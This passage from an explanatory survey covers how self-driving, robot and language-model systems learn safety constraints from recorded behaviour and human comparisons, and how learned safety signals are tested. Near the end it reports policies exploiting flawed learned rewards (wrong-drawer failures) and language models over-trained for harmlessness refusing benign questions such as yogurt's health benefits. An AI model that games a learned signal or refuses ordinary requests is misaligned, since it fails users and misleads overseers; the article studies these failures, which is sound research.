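because if more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of trips cost over $\ell$, those trips alone would push the average above $\varepsilon\ell$. This is often stricter than necessary. In a test where a program had to balance a pole on a cart, at least 70% of runs had to stay within the limit, and with this approach 95% did. An algorithm that learned the chance constraint directly came much closer, at 71%.

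The direct algorithm learned different limits from the same German highway recordings depending on $\varepsilon$, the share of trips allowed to exceed the limit. At 10%, the forbidden region included none of the drivers' recorded behaviour, but at 50% it included some. Gaurav notes that the designer has to specify this share in advance, so the recordings can't be used to determine how much of the driving was too risky.

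### One situation, different answers

An ordinary situation can be safe under one of the three notions of safety and unsafe under another. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, one 20 m behind the other.

| Notion of safety | What the researchers specify | What drivers' behaviour adds | Following 20 m behind at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable behaviour | The collision area and how cars move | How late people leave it before they avoid a collision | Probably safe if the rear car reacts at once and has equally good brakes |
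| Shared responsibility | The minimum distance and a one-second prediction | How much each driver contributes | Safe, and with equal shares the rear car could even accelerate by almost 5 m/s² |
| Average cost | The task, the limit and what the cost can depend on | Which combinations of speed and distance are costly | Costly, since the learned gap is about 100 m, but acceptable if it is rare |

The first two answers look too lenient for a human driver, who needs time to react. Cosner and colleagues' prediction assumes that both cars keep their speed for the next second, so it leaves out the chance that the front car will brake suddenly. The average-cost method treats the gap as costly only because the recorded drivers seldom drove that close, and it doesn't calculate stopping distances. If those drivers had all tailgated, the method would have learned to accept a shorter gap.

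These notions are more useful to a self-driving car together than as alternatives. Foreseeable behaviour helps it decide whether it can still avoid a collision, and responsibility helps it decide whether to act now or leave room for the other driver to act. An average can show whether it takes more risk over a year than people do. Each notion still requires a definition of a collision. In all three studies, the researchers specified that definition and took only the margins around it from the drivers.

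### Custom, near misses and crashes

Recorded traffic is most useful as evidence of local custom. If drivers in a city expect merging cars to wait, a self-driving car should know that, even if another custom would work equally well. Customs are dangerous mainly when drivers follow different ones. Suppose a merging car learned to drive where others make room, so its responsibility is −1, and it meets a driver who expects it to wait, so hers is also −1. The total is −2, and the safety guarantee fails even though each is behaving normally by the standards of the place where they learned to drive. Cosner and colleagues leave comparing regions to future work, and until someone does it, responsibility shares learned in one part of Boston are a risky guide to driving anywhere else.

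Near misses are harder to interpret. If a driver looks at her phone and the car in front has to speed up to avoid her, the recording contains no collision. An algorithm that treats collision-free driving as safe will learn that drivers using their phones can leave evasive action to others. In the example with the 8.4 m gap, the rear driver who does nothing gets a responsibility of −1, and the front driver who accelerates at 2 m/s² gets 1. A few such cases among thousands of normal ones would have little effect, but a common bad habit would influence what the algorithm learns. Leung and colleagues' method can also learn from examples labelled as unsafe, which would make better use of near misses, but their experiments relied on safe examples.

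Crashes are too rare to appear in recordings of this size. Gaurav and colleagues also selected recordings of cars that travelled the whole stretch of highway, which would have excluded any trip that a crash cut short. Drivers' caution may reflect crashes they have experienced or heard about, but the recordings don't show whether that caution is enough.

Some later work still learns limits from demonstrations. *DRIVE* (2025) infers soft constraints from expert driving and builds them directly into the program that plans the car's path. These constraints serve comfort and efficiency as well as safety, which is useful for planning but makes it harder to tell which ones a car must not break.

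Other recent work estimates risk instead of inferring a limit from what drivers avoid. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) examines hard braking as an indicator of how dangerous a stretch of road is. An advantage of this measure is that people brake hard far more often than they crash. An algorithm that learns from demonstrations would treat braking hard for a child as safe behaviour to copy, while a risk analyst would correctly treat the same event as evidence that the situation was already unsafe, even though braking was the safe response.

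Researchers have also given more attention to the context in which people drive. *How Much Is Too Much?* (2025), for example, adapts the detection of risky driving to the circumstances. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that crash prediction has to learn from events that did not happen. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) learns about risk from comparisons, which, unlike crash records, can rank two drives that both ended safely.

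## Asking people to judge behaviour as well as watching it

People can judge behaviour that nobody should demonstrate. For example, anyone watching a simulated robot can tell that knocking over a stack of plates is worse than burning toast.

Judgements can also distinguish a harm from the moments leading up to it. Recordings of a careful driver fit both a rule against hitting a wall and a rule against getting too close to stop, but an annotator who labels single moments can mark the impact as unsafe without marking the approach. People who also give reasons can explain why they avoid something when their behaviour doesn't make that clear. Ruth, for example, can say that she leaves the shelf above her stove empty because of her bad shoulder.

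Giving a judgement is itself a kind of behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies here. The algorithm still needs the assumption that people call behaviour unsafe because they want to avoid it.

### From comparisons to costs

Most methods that learn from comparisons use a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If runs $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ have costs $C(\tau_1)$ and $C(\tau_2)$, the probability that an annotator prefers the first is

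$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\sigma\big(C(\tau_2)-C(\tau_1)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

Suppose each broken plate adds 1 to a run's cost, and the annotator compares a run that breaks one plate with a run that breaks three. The costs differ by 2, so she prefers the first run 88% of the time. Training adjusts the cost function to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

She would also choose correctly 88% of the time between 11 broken plates and 13, so comparisons provide no information about the overall level of cost. They also provide little about the size of large differences. Under the model, she would choose wrongly about once in 22,000 comparisons if one run is ten plates worse than the other, and practically never if it is a hundred plates worse. An annotator who never makes mistakes provides even less information about scale, because multiplying every learned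 cost by ten makes her choices more probable under the model. The learned scale then depends on details such as when training stops.

Li and colleagues also collect a label for each run, safe or unsafe. They treat each label as a comparison with an imaginary run exactly at the limit, with a learned cost of zero, so the probability of the label "safe" is $\sigma(-\hat C)$, where $\hat C$ is the run's learned cost. The labels show where the limit is, but not how far an unsafe run goes beyond it.

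### When the worst runs look too mild

An agent that has to keep its average cost under a limit needs to know how bad its worst runs are. Suppose a robot's limit is 20. Nine runs out of ten cost 10, and in the tenth the robot pulls down a shelf, which costs 150. The average is 24, so the robot is over the limit. A learned cost function that scores the tenth run at 60 still ranks the runs correctly and correctly identifies which are over 20, but it puts the average at 15, so the robot seems safe.

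Li and colleagues argue that this is a common problem, because one accident often leads to others. A robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to be in a dangerous position afterwards, so the distribution of costs is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few runs have very high costs. The Bradley-Terry model tends to produce a more symmetric distribution, which underestimates the costs of the worst runs.

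Their remedy is a *dead zone* of width $\delta$ above the limit. The training loss, which the algorithm tries to minimise, becomes

$$-\log\sigma(-\hat C)\ \text{ for a safe run}\qquad\text{and}\qquad -\log\sigma(\hat C-\delta)\ \text{ for an unsafe one.}$$

With $\delta=0$ this is the ordinary model. With $\delta=1$, an unsafe run needs a learned cost one point higher to reach the same loss. Another term in the loss rewards variation among the learned costs, which is meant to give the agent a clearer signal to learn from.

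The researchers tested the method on six simulated robot tasks, where a script that knew the true cost supplied all the comparisons and labels. These are the average true costs on the three navigation tasks.

| Task | Limit | Agent given the true cost | Ordinary Bradley-Terry | With the dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Push an object | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
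| Press buttons | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

The agents trained with the ordinary model exceeded the limit on all three tasks, although the model estimated that their cost was within it. The dead zone brought the cost below the limit and hardly reduced the reward, except on the pushing task, where the reward fell from 4.1 to 3.2. On the button task, the ordinary model predicted the labels slightly more accurately (82% against 80%), which shows that a cost function can classify runs well and still get the average cost badly wrong.

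### Does the margin recover the scale?

Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone gives every unsafe run a higher learned cost at every step of training, and conclude that it produces a heavier tail. But the proof doesn't show that the worst runs gain the most. With $\delta=1$, the extra push is about 0.24 on a run just over the limit, with a learned cost of 0.5, but 0.01 on a run with a learned cost of 5. Correcting an underestimated tail would require a larger push on the worse runs.

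In the proof's setting, the gain is also always less than $\delta$. The dead-zone cost minus $\delta$ follows the same updates as the ordinary cost but starts lower, so it stays lower. A run whose cost is too low by 90 would gain less than one point. In practice, a neural network adjusts the costs of many runs together and also learns from the comparisons, so the effect could be larger, but the proof doesn't establish that.

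The researchers also varied the width of the dead zone. They used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far the learned distribution of costs was from the true one. This distance is roughly how far one would have to move the probability to turn one distribution into the other.

| Width $\delta$ | Goal: true cost (limit 20) | Goal: distance | Push: true cost (limit 35) | Push: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
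| 0 | 28.1 | 38.9 | 42.5 | 36.1 |
| 0.1 | 27.5 | 33.5 | 40.3 | 35.8 |
| 1 | 18.5 | 16.8 | 34.9 | 20.3 |
| 2 | 16.5 | 29.1 | 30.9 | 23.6 |

With a margin of width 1, the learned distribution is much closer to the true one, which suggests that the margin does more than add caution. Li and colleagues also tried giving the ordinary model a stricter limit on the goal task, which gave a worse trade-off between reward and safety. But the true cost falls steadily as the margin widens, and nothing in the method stops it at the right level. A width of 1 worked best on these tasks, but Li and colleagues needed the true cost to find that out.

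A driving test points more towards caution, because the dead zone seems to have made the agent safer without bringing the learned cost distribution much closer to the true one. The distance was 5.9 with the dead zone and 6.0 without it, but the agent trained with the dead zone stayed within the limit, while the one trained with the ordinary model exceeded it.

During the agent's training, the algorithm adjusts the width so that the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the share in new labels. This adjustment can't detect the error in the shelf example, where one run in ten is unsafe whether the cost of an unsafe run is 60 or 150. To learn the scale, the algorithm needs judgements that depend on it. For example, an annotator could state the largest chance of a fire she would accept to save one plate.

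### Users who want different things

Comparisons usually come from many people, who may disagree about what the robot should do but agree about what it must not do. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, try to learn the shared rule from comparisons that mix the two. They assume that a user of type $z$ scores each step as

$$r(s,a,z)=r_{\text{user}}(s,a,z)+r_{\text{share}}(s,a),$$

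where $r_{\text{share}}$ is $-K$ for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise.

They prove that every user prefers every safe run to every unsafe one if

$$K>2L\,\max|r_{\text{user}}| ,$$

where $L$ is the number of steps in a run. Suppose a run has 10 steps, and users score each step between −1 and 1 apart from safety. The worst safe run scores −10, and the best run with one unsafe step scores $10-K$, so $K$ has to be more than 20. Given unlimited data, a single score learned from everyone's comparisons then also ranks all safe runs above all unsafe ones.

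For a run of 1,000 steps, $K$ has to be more than 2,000. A value that high is more appropriate for a fire than for a broken plate, since many people would accept a broken plate if the alternative were a robot that did everything badly for an hour. The theorem also assumes that users agree about which steps are unsafe.

The learned score reflects users' goals as well as the rule they share. Suppose most users want toast, a few want coffee, and nobody wants broken plates. The score ranks broken plates last, but it also ranks toast above coffee. If a designer adds this score to the reward for a new task, such as making coffee, the robot may make toast instead.

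A second theorem gives a condition under which the learned ranking matches one group's ranking completely. Let $|\mathcal T|$ be the number of possible runs, and consider every pair of runs that users disagree about. Let $N$ be the smallest number of runs that the group ranks between the two members of such a pair. The group's preferences decide the whole ranking if its share of the data is more than

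$$\frac{|\mathcal T|-1}{N+|\mathcal T|} .$$

With only three possible runs (toast, coffee and a broken plate), $N$ is zero and the threshold is two-thirds. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in this example any majority would be enough.

Lin and Brown therefore use the comparisons to learn skills instead of adding the learned score to the new reward. Their algorithm groups the comparisons by user, infers what type of user each group came from, and learns a separate skill for each type. A second policy then chooses which skill to use at each step and is trained only on the new task's reward. In the kitchen, it could combine parts of the toast skill and the coffee skill, neither of which breaks plates. Any combination of skills is safe if every skill is optimal for its type of user. The further the skills are from optimal, the higher the bound on violations.

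The experiments used six simulated environments, and a script with access to the true rewards generated the comparisons. In the following averages, a reward of 1 matches that of an agent with access to the true safety cost, and a cost of 1 matches that of an agent trained only on the task reward.

| What the agent learned from | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward and true safety cost | 1.00 | 0.01 |
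| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward plus a score from comparisons about safety alone | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Equal mix of task reward and a score from mixed comparisons | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Skills, using a learned reward | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Skills, learned directly from comparisons | 0.92 | 0.02 |

The skills were usually safe, though not always safer than the simple mix. In the environment where the robot had to reach a target, the skills based on a learned reward had a cost of 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the mix. The skills had a clearer advantage when the data was unbalanced. When one type of user supplied ten times as many comparisons as each of the others, the skill method's averages changed by less than 0.02, while the mix got worse by at least 0.1. Randomly reversing some comparisons made the skills less safe but hardly affected the task reward.

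The third row of the table suggests an easier solution when researchers can choose what to ask annotators. If annotators compare runs only for safety, nothing about toast or coffee gets into the score, and adding the score to the task reward works almost as well as knowing the true cost.

### Asking for the reason

Another way to separate safety from other preferences is to ask why someone prefers a run. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) does this with real people and a car racing game. Its method, DROPJ, first learns a simulator from recorded driving. A person then drives in this simulator for about five minutes, making some mistakes on purpose. Finally, a person watches pairs of short clips and says whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which is better.

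People can give feedback on simulated crashes instead of real ones, but the simulator can show a crash realistically only if the original recordings include something similar. For real robots, the researchers suggest staging harmless failures, such as dropping plastic cups instead of porcelain ones.

The person's reason changes the probability that the model should assign to their choice. This target is 1 if the other clip was unsafe, 0.75 if both clips were safe, and 0.5 if both were unsafe. In the Bradley-Terry model, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a score difference of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 points, so training on an ordinary preference stops widening the gap between the scores once it reaches that size, while training on a preference based on safety keeps widening it. The target of 0.5 treats two unsafe clips as equally bad, so with a single safety reason the method can't learn that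 one accident is worse than another.

One person judged 500 pairs for each version of the method. The car trained with reasons drove on the grass significantly less than the cars trained with plain preferences, but it drove more cautiously and covered less of the track than the best of those cars. Judging a pair took about 7.9 seconds with reasons and 7.1 without. At 7.9 seconds each, a person would need about 44 hours to answer the 20,000 queries that Li and colleagues' script answered for each robot task. It would probably take longer, because runs in those tasks can last 1,000 steps and these clips lasted only 20.

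A second person judged the same clips. Where both people gave an answer, they disagreed on 2% of pairs that included an unsafe clip and 23% of pairs in which both clips were safe. This fits Lin and Brown's assumption that people can share a safety rule and still differ in their other preferences. But the rule here, that driving on the grass was unsafe, was unusually clear. Both people also skipped 172 of the 600 pairs, often because the clips were ambiguous or the simulator had produced something odd.

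Wrong answers about safety did far more damage than other wrong answers. The car still drove well and rarely touched the grass when the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, but its driving broke down once more than 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong.

In a harder version of the game, the car also had to avoid potholes and other cars, and the person named the most serious problem in each pair. The designer then chose a target for each type of problem. With a target of 1 for grass and 0.95 for potholes, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes. With the targets reversed, it drove onto the grass to keep well away from potholes. Lowering the target for collisions to 0.75 led to more crashes, which often pushed the car into potholes.

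These reasons came from a fixed list. If Ruth can choose only between "too hot" and "too heavy", she can't tell the robot about her shoulder. The designer also set the targets, so the person could say what was wrong with a clip but not how much it mattered.

### Blaming a moment for the whole run

Annotators can save time by labelling longer segments of behaviour, but then the algorithm has to infer which moment was unsafe. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, ask annotators to label a segment "unsafe" if anything unsafe happens in it. Their algorithm, RLSF, gives every state the label of its segment, and learns to treat a state as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

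Labelling long segments tends to make the learned cost too high. Suppose a robot opens a cupboard in ten runs and then breaks a plate in six of them. Six of the ten runs are labelled unsafe, so the algorithm learns that opening the cupboard is unsafe. Long segments also make it harder to distinguish a crash from the approach to it. A car that is too close to a wall to stop appears only in runs that end in a crash, so the algorithm marks the approach as unsafe too and again learns something like the backward reachable tube.

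More data or shorter segments reduce the error, but Chirra and colleagues show that only labels for single steps are guaranteed to remove it. They used single-step labels for their hardest navigation tasks and for driving, and labels for whole runs elsewhere. A script with access to the true cost supplied all the labels, and the researchers say the approach still needs testing with real people.

They also transferred the learned cost to a robot with a different body, after leaving out information about the first robot's own movements. On a task with a boundary, the new robot broke the rule on 0.18% of steps, compared with 0.63% for one trained on the true cost, but it also earned less reward. We would expect both results if the learned cost is slightly too strict.

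RLSF requires a known limit on cost, whereas *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) requires neither the limit nor the cost itself. People or a script label all or part of a run as acceptable or unacceptable. From these labels, a model estimates the probability that the run is still acceptable by multiplying one factor per step. For example, factors of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.1 give a probability of 0.09, which is low mostly because of the third step. The cost of each step is the negative logarithm of its factor, here 0.05, 0.05 and 2.3.

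The designer specifies what share of runs must be acceptable, which was 90% in the main experiments. This avoids the problem of scale, because the algorithm needs only the rate of unacceptable runs. But like a chance constraint, the method treats a broken plate and a fire alike if both lead to rejection. Low and colleagues therefore describe the learned costs as useful for control, not as a recovery of the true costs.

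In their main comparison, a script supplied the labels, and the average true cost on each of the eight tasks was between 11 and 24, within the hidden limit of 25. They also ran a small study in which a person labelled whether a simulated cheetah fell over within 150 steps. With 100 labelled runs per training run, TraCeS avoided falls more often than RLSF and a simpler method. A fall is easy to see, though, so the study provides little evidence about harder judgements.

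Bayesian methods can represent the uncertainty that the labels leave by assigning a probability to each candidate cost function instead of choosing one. Lin and Brown cite a 2024 method by Papadimitriou and Brown that infers constraints this way from preferences between demonstrations. It uses margins, which require a model to separate better behaviour from worse by some minimum amount. A Bayesian method still can't recover a scale that the comparisons don't contain, but it can give a wide range of plausible costs instead of a single figure that is too low.

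### Harmlessness in language models

With language models, annotators compare pieces of text instead of movements. In Safe reinforcement learning from human feedback (Safe RLHF), which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2024, annotators judge separately which of two answers is more helpful and which is less harmful. They also label answers as safe or unsafe. According to Li and colleagues, the helpfulness comparisons train a reward model and the harmlessness comparisons train a cost model, both with the Bradley-Terry formula. The language model then learns to give helpful answers while keeping its expected cost under a limit.

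Asking people separate questions about helpfulness and harm avoids much of the ambiguity in recorded behaviour. If someone prefers a polite refusal to detailed instructions for making a poison, her choice alone doesn't show whether she finds the instructions dangerous or just badly written. With two questions, she can say that the instructions are more helpful than the refusal and also more harmful.

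Li and colleagues used these human judgements to train Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, with and without their dead zone. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the trained models' answers with the original model's. The table shows how often Gemini preferred the trained model's answers.

| Training method | More helpful | More harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for helpfulness only | 72.5% | 60.7% |
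| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 80.7% | 82.1% |

Training for helpfulness alone also made the answers more harmless, which Li and colleagues attribute to a correlation between the two qualities in language. For a robot, by contrast, speed and safety usually conflict. The extra improvement from their method is harder to explain by heavy tails, because they based that argument on one collision leading to another, and a single answer has no obvious equivalent.

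In Safe RLHF, people's judgements of harmlessness affect the results only through the cost model, and the limit on harm applies to the average of that model's scores. If the model underestimates the harm in a few terrible answers, the average can fall within the limit when it shouldn't. A later variant, HC-RLHF, adds a statistical safety test, but that test also depends on how well the scores reflect what people consider harmful.

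## How a learned safety signal can be checked

A carmaker that learns a minimum following distance from recorded drivers needs the correct distance to check it against. But if it already knew the correct distance, it could have programmed the car with that instead.

### Inventing a rule so that there is an answer

The field's main benchmark, a shared set of tests for comparing algorithms, uses made-up constraints. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) explain that recordings of real drivers can't serve as demonstrations because nobody knows the exact constraints human drivers obey. So they chose constraints themselves, trained programs to earn as much reward as possible while obeying them, and kept only the runs without a violation. The benchmark then tests whether algorithms can work out each constraint from those runs.

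Five of the tests use simulated robots that must not move past a certain point. In two others, a car drives along a German highway among vehicles that follow the recorded paths of cars driven by people. The car must stay at or below 40 m/s in one test and at least 20 m from other vehicles in the other. In both, a program rather than a person demonstrates the driving.

Each algorithm trains a new agent under the constraint it has learned, and that agent is scored on two measures. The *violation rate* is the share of runs in which the agent breaks the true rule, and the *feasible reward* is the reward it collects before breaking the rule. Both are needed because an agent that never moves has no violations. In the highway task, a method adapted from imitation learning had the lowest violation rates, 14% and 19%, but its rewards were far below those of every other method because the car kept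 leaving the road.

The benchmark also introduced the variational method. Anwar and colleagues' network gives a single number for how permissible an action is, while the variational method gives a probability distribution over that number. The network outputs the two parameters of a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1. Parameters of 9 and 1 have the same average as 90 and 10, which is 0.9, but the second distribution is about a third as wide and so expresses more certainty. If $\phi$ is the permissibility, $\mathcal D$ the demonstrations and $q$ the learned distribution, training maximises

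$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal D\mid\phi)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\phi\mid\mathcal D)\,\|\,p(\phi)\big).$$

The first term measures how well the constraint explains the demonstrations. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a starting distribution $p(\phi)$, which discourages the algorithm from forbidding more than necessary. The agent must satisfy constraints sampled from the learned distribution, so uncertainty makes it more careful.

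| Test | Violation rate, Anwar and colleagues' method | Violation rate, variational method |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-like robot | 40% | 0% |
| Four-legged robot | 0% | 2% |
| Pole on a cart | 73% | 39% |
| Walking robot | 19% | 7% |
| Swimming robot | 88% | 59% |
| Highway, speed | 31% | 24% |
| Highway, distance | 41% | 31% |

The variational method usually did better, but these are poor results for rules that consist of one number. They also come from clean demonstrations. When Liu and colleagues added random actions, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the recordings contained a violation, the new agents broke the rule more often and earned less reward. Anwar and colleagues' method was the most robust, but it got much worse at 80%. Real traffic can easily fall in this range, since 43% of British car drivers speed on 30 mph roads. Human violations may also be harder to handle than random ones, because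 drivers who break a speed limit all err in the same direction.

An algorithm could recover both highway rules perfectly and still permit dangerous driving. A car travelling at 40 m/s (144 km/h), 20 m behind the car in front, would obey both rules but cover that gap in half a second. Gaurav and colleagues' algorithm learned from real drivers a gap of at least 125 m at that speed.

Liu and colleagues tried stricter limits. Speed limits of 30 and 35 m/s are closer to those in most countries, but in many of the recordings the car was already going faster than that at the start. A gap of 60 m matches the usual advice to stay two seconds behind at the average speed of about 30 m/s, but even agents that knew this rule drove badly, often leaving the road to keep the gap. The final limits are reasonable for comparing algorithms, but a perfect score on them is not evidence that an algorithm can learn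 a safe distance.

### Four questions that need different tests

"Is the learned signal right?" can mean at least four things, and a signal can pass a test of one while failing the others.

| Question | What a test requires | How a bad signal can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Does it match recorded behaviour? | Recordings that the algorithm hasn't seen | The demonstrators share a bad habit |
| Does it match the hidden rule? | The true rule | The rule itself is unsafe |
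| Does it keep a new policy safe? | A newly trained policy and a way to count harm | The test leaves out the dangerous situations |
| Does it match what people endorse? | People's considered judgements | People misjudge the danger |

Agreement with recorded behaviour is the easiest thing to measure with real people. *DRIFT* (2026), for example, calculates a map of the risk around a vehicle and checks it against recorded traffic. The map scored 89% on a measure of how often drivers' lane changes led towards areas it rated as lower-risk, compared with 82% and 78% for two earlier maps. Such agreement is useful for predicting what drivers will do, but a map that missed the same dangers that drivers miss would also score well.

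Matching behaviour is weak evidence that an algorithm has found the rule behind it. In the benchmark's small grids, where the researchers could compare learned and true constraints cell by cell, most algorithms produced agents that moved much like the demonstrator. But the constraints these algorithms learned were very different from the true ones, and usually too large.

Such mistakes can matter once the task changes, so a better test uses new tasks. *ILCL* (2025) trained new agents under its learned constraints in 18 environments that the algorithm hadn't seen. The researchers then generated 1,000 runs with varied starting points or goals, and counted a run as a violation if any step broke the true rule. They had also given every algorithm the features relevant to that rule, which would be impossible if the rule were unknown.

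When the safety rule is unknown, researchers can count harm directly. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* uses crashes and near-crashes from a study that followed 100 cars for a year, and a second, larger study to check whether the results carry over to other drivers and places. Crashes provide an outside check because they can be identified without knowing what the drivers intended. But about two million miles of driving produced only 180 usable sequences of dangerous events, and somebody still had to decide what counts as a near-crash.

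### A trained policy looks for the mistakes

Machine-learning researchers usually test a model on examples they kept out of its training. This test can be badly misleading for a safety signal that an agent will train against. Suppose a kitchen robot can take 1,000 routes, and the 100 fastest are dangerous. A classifier that labels every safe route correctly and misses only five of the dangerous ones is 99.5% accurate. But the fastest route it permits is one of those five, so a robot that maximises speed among the permitted routes will take it on every trip.

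*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of learning from human judgements, notes that any learned score has to be reliable in the cases that optimisation will lead to, which may be rare in its test data.

An experiment with robot arms shows how hard such errors can be to detect. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy to open the middle one of several drawers, using a learned reward that scores video of each attempt. The reward measures success rather than safety, but errors in a learned cost can also be hard to detect. The reward looked accurate, because it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time.

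Most of those failures were attempts that achieved very little, which are easy to recognise. When the robot opened the wrong drawer instead, the reward ranked a success above it only 54% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. Wrong-drawer attempts made up about 17% of failures. The overall figure is a weighted average,

$$0.17\times 0.54+0.83\times 0.91\approx 0.85,$$

where 0.91 is the accuracy on the other failures that the published figures imply. Good performance on the easy cases conceals the bad performance on the hard ones.

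Training then makes the hard cases more common. When a policy has to stay close to its starting behaviour, the best one changes the probability of each run $\tau$ according to its learned score $\hat r$:

$$p_{\text{new}}(\tau)\ \propto\ p_{\text{old}}(\tau)\,e^{\hat r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where a smaller $\beta$ allows a bigger change. Suppose a robot at first opens the right drawer 20% of the time, the wrong one 15% of the time, and otherwise gets nowhere. If opening either drawer scores 0.8, getting nowhere scores 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.3, training raises the right drawer to 46% and the wrong one to 34%. Anyone who tracked only the success rate would be pleased.

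The real results followed this pattern. Training raised successes by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete raised successes by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6. On a physical arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8% to 24% of trials.

Luo and colleagues also found that they could predict the problem before training by comparing the scores of different kinds of failure in the untrained policy's runs. On a second task, stacking cubes, this comparison correctly identified which of three arrangements would go wrong. Stacks of the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and didn't rise in the other two. The check takes little work, but somebody has to think of "wrong object" as a category first, which brings back the problem of listing hazards in advance.

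Language models exploit learned signals in the same way. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports that models trained heavily for harmlessness refused to answer questions such as what the health benefits of yogurt are. The learned harmlessness reward model rewarded these refusals, but a different reward model, not used in the training, penalised them. Scoring a policy with a second model is therefore worthwhile, although two models trained on similar judgements could make the same error.

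Methods such as Anwar and colleagues' offer some protection against this, because they keep correcting the constraint while agents train against it. The correction stops once the constraint is finished, so a robot that uses the constraint for a new task can find new mistakes in it, and there are no demonstrations of that task to expose them.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a policy has finished training and completes $n$ test runs without a violation. If its true violation rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the probability of this is $(1-p)^n$. The rates that we can rule out with 95% confidence are those that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. Setting $(1-p)^n=0.05$ and taking logarithms gives

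$$p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The variational method's hundred clean runs on the cheetah-like robot therefore show only that its violation rate is probably below 3%. A thousand clean runs would lower that bound to 0.3%. A manufacturer would need about 300,000 breakfasts without a fire to establish that a household robot starts a fire on fewer than 1 in 100,000 breakfasts. With 1,000 test robots each making one breakfast a day, that would take 300 days. If there were one fire during testing, the manufacturer would need about 474,000 breakfasts in total to establish the same bound.

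Simulators can produce 300,000 runs quickly, but the runs have to be independent and resemble real use. If the simulator has no toddlers in it, the bound doesn't apply to homes with toddlers. If the manufacturer changes the policy, it has to restart the count unless it can show that the change doesn't matter. The calculation also needs a way to recognise violations. If that is the learned signal, 300,000 clean runs only show that the policy satisfies the signal, including its mistakes.

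### Confidence in a constraint

Some methods build a statistical guarantee into the learning. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that lets the user choose a confidence level, such as 90%. The algorithm should then return a constraint that, with that probability, is at least as strict as the true one.

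Like the variational method, it describes the permissibility $\phi$ of a manoeuvre with a beta distribution, but it uses a cautious value $\phi^*$, chosen so that $P(\phi\ge\phi^*)\ge 0.9$, instead of the average. Suppose the evidence about a lane change amounts to nine similar demonstrations in its favour and none against. The average of $\phi$ is then 0.91, but $\phi^*$ is 0.79. With 99 demonstrations, they are 0.99 and 0.98. More data therefore loosens the constraint without lowering the confidence. If the resulting policy earns too little reward, the user can collect more demonstrations or accept less confidence.

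The tests used programs as demonstrators on five simulated robots with random disturbances. At a confidence of 70%, the violation rate fell below 30% on four of them, but not on the pole-balancing task. The violation rate and the confidence measure different things, although Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues treat this result as agreement with the chosen confidence. An agent can break the true rule even under a strict enough constraint, because it only has to satisfy the constraint on average. The researchers acknowledge that the method can't guarantee that a policy will obey the true constraint.

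The guarantee is also relative to the demonstrators. The algorithm assumes that they never make mistakes and that the reward is known. The paper explains $\phi$ as the share of people who would judge a manoeuvre safe, but the algorithm estimates this from the demonstrations rather than by asking people. The paper suggests using the method to find a gap between cars that is safe in practice with 90% confidence. At best, the method could find the smallest gap that the recorded drivers accept, even if that gap is dangerous.

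Researchers also can't easily check whether a method that reports 90% confidence is right 90% of the time. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues tested this with 250 permitted and 250 forbidden runs per robot, and their method's probabilities were more accurate than the variational method's on four of the five robots. They needed to know the true constraint to sort the runs into permitted and forbidden.

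### A safety test for language models

HC-RLHF, the extension of Safe RLHF, puts the guarantee in a separate test at the end. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, set aside some of the prompts before training. They train the language model under a deliberately pessimistic limit on harm, then have it answer the reserved prompts. If the $m$ answers have an average learned cost of $\bar C$ and a standard deviation of $s$, the model passes when

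$$\bar C+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\ \le\ 0 .$$

The multiplier $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on how often the user is willing to let an unsafe model through. Suppose that is 10%, the average cost is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 4. With 400 answers, the left-hand side is −0.24 and the model passes. With 25 answers, it is 0.55 and the algorithm reports that it found no solution. It is sensible for a safety test to depend on the amount of evidence as well as the average.

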